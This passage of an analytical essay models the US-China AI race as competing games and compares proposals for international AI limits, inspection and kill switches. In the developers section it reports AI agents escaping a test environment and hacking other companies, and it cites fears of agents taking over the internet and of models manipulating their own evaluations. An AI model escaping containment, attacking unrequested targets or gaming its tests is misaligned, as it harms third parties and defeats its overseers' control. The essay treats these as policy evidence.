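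That reply is convincing only if the two powers accept limits at least as strict as those they impose on others. It would not justify letting them keep building more capable systems while stopping everyone else from catching up. The nuclear treaty let the states that drafted it keep their weapons, and Stafford and Trager's bargain would let an AI leader go on to win the race. Even an equal pause could lock in the lead of American and Chinese companies if it lasted long enough.

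The history of the nuclear treaty also shows that excluded states can win concessions when the great powers need their cooperation. In AI, they might ask for access to permitted systems and a vote on whether to renew the limit. Kindleberger thought international institutions with real authority would be the most attractive replacement for a hegemon, but perhaps the least likely. Negotiating with every country before anyone paused could take years, so the two powers could stop their own projects first and negotiate other countries' obligations during the pause, as long as no third country was close enough to overtake them.

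## What governments, developers and voters say and do

Researchers have mostly had to assume the payoffs in an AI race, but the conduct of governments and companies gives some evidence of what the payoffs are. In 2026, many governments and companies talked openly about slowing down.

### How each game would look from outside

A state's behavior should depend on how it ranks the outcomes:

| Game | If its rival is racing | If its rival has provably stopped | Attitude to inspections |
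|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races, unless it expects a penalty | Wants to inspect its rival without being inspected |
| Assurance game | Races | Stops | Offers inspections to prove that it has stopped |
| Chicken | Holds back | Races | Wants its rival to believe that it will never stop |

Racing is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Neither power has provably stopped, so nobody has seen how the other would react. The best evidence is how each treats inspections and what sacrifices it accepts for restraint.

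Statements are much weaker evidence than actions. A state that intends to race still wants its rival to pause, so it has as much reason to sound cooperative as a sincere state does. Suppose a government is equally likely to be in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and that 90 percent of governments in the first would call for cooperation, compared with 80 percent in the second. Such a call would raise the probability of an assurance game from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If 60 percent of governments in an assurance game would admit foreign inspectors, but only 10 percent of those in a prisoner's dilemma, admitting them would raise the probability from 50 percent to 86 percent.

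Hostile statements can mislead too. A government that wants a deal may hide its interest to get better terms or please its supporters, and in a game of chicken, a state gains by seeming determined never to slow down.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, then went more than two years without another (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

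In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that their governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) concludes that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match.

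Both governments then announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, which lists both in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), reports that the dialogue's next exchange is due in November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

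Setting up an incident channel is mostly a coordination problem, like the reporting formats discussed earlier. Both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, whatever they think about racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. A channel is useful, but agreeing to one is weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit.

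Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, says Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. A government that worries about its rival's accidents believes that some of the harm from a race would fall on itself. An assurance game requires that belief, but the harm must also outweigh the gain from racing alone.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts of the meeting differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it did not mention any agreement on guardrails or military AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails. Euronews'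 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But a promise that only one side describes in public is hard to enforce, since the other side can deny making it. The promise would also restrict how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

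Each government may also be holding talks for reasons unrelated to the danger. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier round that China seemed to treat as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations, while the United States treated it as risk management. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. In an assurance game, suspicion about the other side's motives could be enough to keep both sides racing.

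In early November, Trump said he would accept guardrails only if they did not leave the United States far behind China. In an assurance game, his condition would instead be that China also restrain itself. A treaty that froze the American lead would satisfy him, but China would have good reason to refuse it. If China set the same condition for itself, the two could agree only on terms that left neither far behind the other.

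### Chips and money

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, and that China had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry.

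Export controls are consistent with more than one game. A government may try to slow its rival because it wants to win a race, or because it wants to be careful and slow down without being overtaken. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that is very close behind refuses to stop, so a somewhat wider gap could make a deal easier.

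China cannot easily tell these motives apart. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so China also has a reason to sound responsible about AI. At the UN Security Council that week, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. If the controls convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to win, those leaders will be less willing to risk pausing, even if they would prefer a mutual pause.

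China has called for cooperation, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi has presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, but Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models, according to Quartz (2026). Such limits could keep dangerous systems from criminals or valuable ones from rivals.

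Investment is harder to dismiss than speeches because it costs money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40 percent of the US stock market to expectations about AI. Roussel and colleagues write that Eddie Wu, chief executive of China's Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Critics of a moratorium cite that plan as a reason for the United States not to stop alone.

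Heavy investment can also change which game a government is in. Suppose that, in the earlier assurance game, pausing would also cause a fall in share prices that costs the government *d*, whatever its rival does:

| Domestic cost of pausing | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Assurance game |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
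| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | −1.5 | Prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause |

If *d* rises to between 1 and 2, a government that once needed only reassurance would also need a penalty. If *d* rises above 2, the government would not want a treaty at all. Governments could therefore find a limit harder to accept the longer they wait, unless their fear of catastrophe grows as fast as their economies' dependence on AI.

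### Developers who want to slow down together

Developers have moved further than governments. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios. Fudan University says the proposed pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, and both the United States and China to take part. Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without improving safety much.

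In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, on July 28, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatories at first, and 1,324 by a later count from the programmer Simon Willison. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

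The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It does not call for a pause. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI endorsed the idea and said the world might eventually need to slow the technology.

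Axios calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer slowing down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, because it leaves open whether, if its rivals paused, a company would rather pause too or race alone.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down AI development. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make progress too fast to control, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that groups of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the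 risk.

Anthropic also acted before its rivals had agreed to do the same. It promised to let in outside evaluators, and by November Amodei said they had started work. This is better evidence than a speech because evaluators can expose a company that breaks its promises. However, they do not require Anthropic to slow down, so it can accept them and continue to race.

OpenAI went further for a time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause model training, and later told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. A company in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would never pause while its rivals raced. For a while, OpenAI must have thought the extra danger from continuing was worse than falling behind competitors. But the company had just had a serious security failure, and pausing to fix it may have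 been in its own interest, so the pause doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a long one to reduce risks that fall mostly on others.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has more to gain from slowing everyone down. Roytburg adds that extensive testing and verification requirements would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

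This objection matters even if Amodei is sincere. He wrote in September that pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Amodei and Anthropic want a slower race that the United States still wins. China could see that as the safe defeat that the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' paper refuses to accept.

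### What the polls ask

American voters seem more cautious than their government. Roussel and colleagues cite three polls:

| Pollster | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 2023 | 61% believed that AI posed risks to humanity |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | 64% believed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable |

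The polls measure different opinions. Roussel and colleagues say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64 percent figure, but that poll's questions were about risk, and a person can think AI is risky without wanting to stop it. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and two of the paper's authors are affiliated with it. The institute's 2025 call for a prohibition drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety, but people who choose to sign a letter are not a representative sample of the public.

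None of the three results shows what Americans would want if China kept going. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence for now may still want the United States to build it before China does. To distinguish the games, a pollster would have to ask whether the United States should stop if inspectors confirmed that China had stopped, and whether it should stop if China had not. A voter who answered yes to the first question and no to the second would have the preferences of an assurance game, while one who answered no to both would want to race whatever China did.

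Roussel and colleagues see the polls, the experts' warnings and the new government safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. In their model, that fear can make a pause possible. But US policy has not moved steadily in that direction. The Biden administration required developers to share safety test results in 2023. The Trump administration first emphasized rapid innovation without guardrails, then signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing shows some concern about the danger, but a country gives up far less by testing models than by pausing development. A rival would also have to wonder whether the next administration would keep this one's promises.

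### "If they do" and "if everyone has to"

Someone convinced that the race is a prisoner's dilemma would give little weight to offers to slow down if others do. Such an offer requires no sacrifice as long as the others are unlikely to accept, and it shifts the blame for the race to them. Meanwhile, the United States restricted China's access to chips in the same week that it discussed safety, and companies on both sides kept investing.

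The skeptic can accept that the developers are sincere, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want a mutual pause if something forces everyone to keep it. A company in that position might campaign for binding rules and still race if the rules depended on trust. Saying "we will slow down if everyone has to" is therefore consistent with either game, unlike "we will slow down if they do", which describes an assurance game.

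Developers have made proposals that fit both games. Anthropic's proposed pause depended on others stopping and on verification, which is what cooperation requires in an assurance game. In November, Amodei called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and a law would make those limits compulsory. Within one country, the difference between the games may not matter much, because a government can verify that companies comply and punish those that do not. Between the United States and China, it determines whether inspections would be enough or an agreement would also need sanctions.

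The skeptic's evidence also has a weakness, because two governments that would both stop if they trusted each other would still control chips and invest heavily. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's evaluators are hard to explain if companies always put speed first. It is therefore plausible that some developers are playing an assurance game, at least when the danger is immediate. There is much less evidence that the two governments are. They have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but states would do that in any of these games, and neither has publicly offered to stop anything if the other does.

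Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A longer list of incidents to report would be useful but would provide little evidence of either government's payoffs. An offer by either government to let foreign inspectors into one of its leading laboratories would be much stronger evidence, particularly if that government did not first demand that the other do the same.

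## How written proposals for AI limits match enforcement to the game

Neither the US nor China has published terms for an AI limit, but researchers outside government have. The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles with a commentary on each. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, from July 2026, presents its recommendations as a story running to 2040.

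The other two proposals are less detailed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests that an international body certify countries for how well they oversee AI. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) outlines a pact in which agreed warning signs trigger a slowdown.

### What the limits restrict

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Companies could keep running existing models but could train them further only within a lower cap. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site.

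The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because such gains would soon make the cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week, could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in a little over four years.

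*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, would let companies keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to monitor the small clusters that could run it.

Plan A would slow development without banning it. In Gan's summary, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. They hold back software improvements but keep building data centers. They also make all AI research public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

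Wagman considers a permanent speed limit unrealistic and would instead have governments negotiate when to slow down. Possible warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

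The country in the lead would usually reach a warning sign first. If only that country had to slow down, its rival could catch up, but if both had to, the rival would stay behind. Two governments could therefore agree on every warning sign and still disagree about who must slow down. Agreeing on a sign also does not reveal where the danger begins. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments often failed to cooperate under that kind of uncertainty, so the pact needs to penalize crossing the agreed line.

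Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets minimum standards. They do not propose a cap. The scheme leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap if states race mainly for military advantage.

### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues write that "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone." Because of this weakest-link assumption, they seek every country's participation. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else might catch up to both countries in a couple of years.

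The draft gives countries a reason to join by letting members own and make AI chips under supervision and normally barring sales of chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. Even members need approval from both the United States and China to buy the machines, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The embargo would do little to a country that already had such an industry, so the draft also allows members to use force against non-members.

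According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. It would not need other countries to join.

The two proposals differ on how dangerous a hidden project would be. In Plan A, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. If total computing power grew a hundredfold, a hidden 1 percent of today's stock would become 0.01 percent of the total. Scher and colleagues answer a similar argument by saying that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share.

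Scher and colleagues are right if AI safety is a weakest-link good, because a hidden project could then cause a catastrophe without overtaking anyone. Plan A's argument works better if most of the danger comes from the most advanced project, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That argument would weaken during the pause, because a secret project could keep advancing while the public ones stood still.

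Trager and colleagues rely on trade restrictions to get countries to join. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. This creates a tipping game, which has the usual weakness of putting little pressure on a country with its own chips and a large home market.

### Who inspects

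An international body can inspect countries without having the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues base their certification scheme partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defenses against money laundering and publicly lists those that fall short. Governments and banks then decide how to treat the listed countries. Under the certification scheme, the new organization would judge each country, and other governments would impose the trade restrictions.

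MIRI's draft has the strongest central inspectorate. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, keep a list of permitted training methods, and have the power to order pauses in training runs. It would share everything it learned with the United States and China, which would also run their own verification programs. An Executive Council would sit above it, with those two countries as its only initial members, each holding a veto.

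Requiring American and Chinese agreement makes some parts of the treaty stricter and others weaker. Inspectors from both countries must approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so either side can stop one. Both governments must approve a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected secret site, so either could block a search of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

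Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against them. On a council of two, the same rule would let an inspection proceed unless both governments objected. Without that rule, the United States and China would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find each other's secret sites.

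Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and other countries could verify what those companies were doing. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

Wagman suggests that the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies could do part of the checking, but points out that they solve the problem inside a laboratory, not between rival countries. A pact based on warning signs would probably need a trusted international judge even more than a FLOP cap would. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation a run used, but experts may disagree about whether a model is trying to manipulate its tests.

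### Who punishes

MIRI's draft leaves the harshest punishment to individual members. A member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the attack, but the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

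As with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, these threats are more credible against a weak state than against a nuclear power. The draft also mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Switching them off would be a form of central punishment, but a veto could block that too.

A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. On paper, this answers Barrett's objection that a state can escape a treaty's penalties by leaving. But a government that left in order to race would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The stronger options they mention include kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's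 clusters.

Plan A makes that idea central and calls it "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. Each side could do this with kill switches, or the two countries could build their new data centers where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

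A kill switch is easy to use and needs no vote, so a threat to use one is more believable than a threat of an airstrike. But the other side would probably respond in kind, so the threat is believable only if the state would rather lose its own new chips than let the violation continue. Both switches would also have to survive a surprise attack. If one side could disable its rival's chips while protecting its own, the switches would help it break out of the limits.

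The plan depends on the switches because computing power keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this growth would make a race much faster if the deal broke down. Total computing power in the scenario is about 100 times higher by 2033 and about 10,000 times higher by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster after a breakdown in 2033, and about 600 times faster after one in 2040.

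If the switches destroyed 99 percent of the added chips, a breakdown in 2033 would leave about twice the original computing power, and the explosion would be about 1.6 times faster. A breakdown in 2040 would leave about 100 times the original, and the explosion would still be 25 times faster. The switches would therefore have to become more reliable as the deal went on. In Gan's example, growth in computing power also shortened the time cooperation could last to less than 19 months, compared with the five years of Plan A's pause.

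*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also says that a breakdown of the deal is a bigger danger than secret projects. If so, stopping the growth in computing power might help more than better inspections.

### Which game the terms assume

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Certification scheme | Wagman's pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and restrictions on research | Slow development, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Minimum standards for civilian AI | A slowdown or pause when warning signs appear |
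| Who must join | Eventually every country | Countries with major AI programs or part of the chip supply chain | Enough trading partners to put pressure on outsiders | At least the United States and China |
| Checks | Central inspectors and national intelligence | Mutual inspection and public research | A central body assesses each country | Evaluators in companies, and checks between rivals |
| Violators | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Loss of computing power added since the deal | Loss of certification and trade | Costs high enough to make compliance worthwhile |
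| Non-members | Chip embargo, and attack if they pursue superintelligence | Little access to chips if the supply chain is inside the deal | Import bans and possibly a chip embargo | Would need separate pressure if they could build dangerous AI |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Each country regulates its own companies | The organization certifies, and states restrict trade | Governments agree on the triggers in advance |
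| Implied game | Assurance game, with force against states that see a prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma turned into an assurance game | Tipping game | Assurance game, with penalties in case it is a prisoner's dilemma |
| Implied supply | Weakest link | Mostly the most advanced projects | Minimum standards, with partial membership still useful | Weakest link among the leading powers |

Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and describe the incentives to defect as "illusory". If every government shared this view, states would be in an assurance game, or would refuse to race even if others did. Good inspections would then provide most of the enforcement needed, and members would hardly need permission to bomb one another. Scher and colleagues say the threat of force is for governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. This is consistent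 with their weakest-link assumption, because one mistaken government would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

But the right to attack on one's own evidence also gives members a reason to fear each other. For the United States and China, the draft combines threats that are hard to believe with inspections that either side can veto. If the authors are right about the payoffs, those two countries need more reassurance and less force.

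Wagman argues that holding back makes sense for a country only if it has "sufficient confidence that the other is also constrained", which is the logic of an assurance game. Wagman adds that the penalty for cheating should be large enough to make compliance rational, which would matter in a prisoner's dilemma. Using both assurance and penalties is sensible when nobody knows the payoffs. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the size of the penalty would matter as much as the choice of warning signs.

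Readers of Plan A have described it in both ways. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an arms control deal that lets each country take its time on safety without worrying that the other will race ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls the deal "trustless", meaning neither side could defect even if it wanted to. Public research and inspections provide reassurance, while the kill switches penalize a state that would otherwise betray its rival. Both parts have to work, but the plan can be designed without knowing which game the two countries are playing.

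The certification scheme suits countries that want access to a large market. It is a poor match for a race between two powers that could each lose everything, because an import ban would be too slow and too mild to stop a breakout. It might work better as a supplement to a stricter deal between the leading powers, giving other countries a reason not to host forbidden projects. Researchers have continued to develop the idea of international oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites Trager and colleagues, recommends a conditional AI safety treaty.

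### How the authors answer objections

Critics of both MIRI's draft and Plan A often object that tracking chips would create a surveillance state. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralized chips and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that the current course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also propose narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency to limit abuse.

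This reply is stronger for chips than for people. Few individuals own 16 H100s, but the research ban could involve interviews with scientists, checks on where they work, and foreign auditors inside some organizations. Plan A avoids some of this by making research public, but a government would still have to look for people who kept their research secret.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a critic warned that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that it includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. One *AI 2040* author conceded that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the same document, might even be better.

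The critic preferred to keep discoveries secret while letting American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then know about any dangerous method and could use it secretly. Secrecy would keep the method from most of the world, but the two countries best able to use it would still have to trust each other.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity for a breakout, giving others much more time to respond. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor it. Countries therefore give up less by joining the treaty, but a violator would already have the hardware it needs for a breakout.

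They accept that governments lack the political will for their treaty and sketch a staged path toward it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and work on verification, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate a cap. Both could complete the early stages while still racing. But by testing inspection methods before agreeing on a cap, they could find out whether their inspectors could enforce one.
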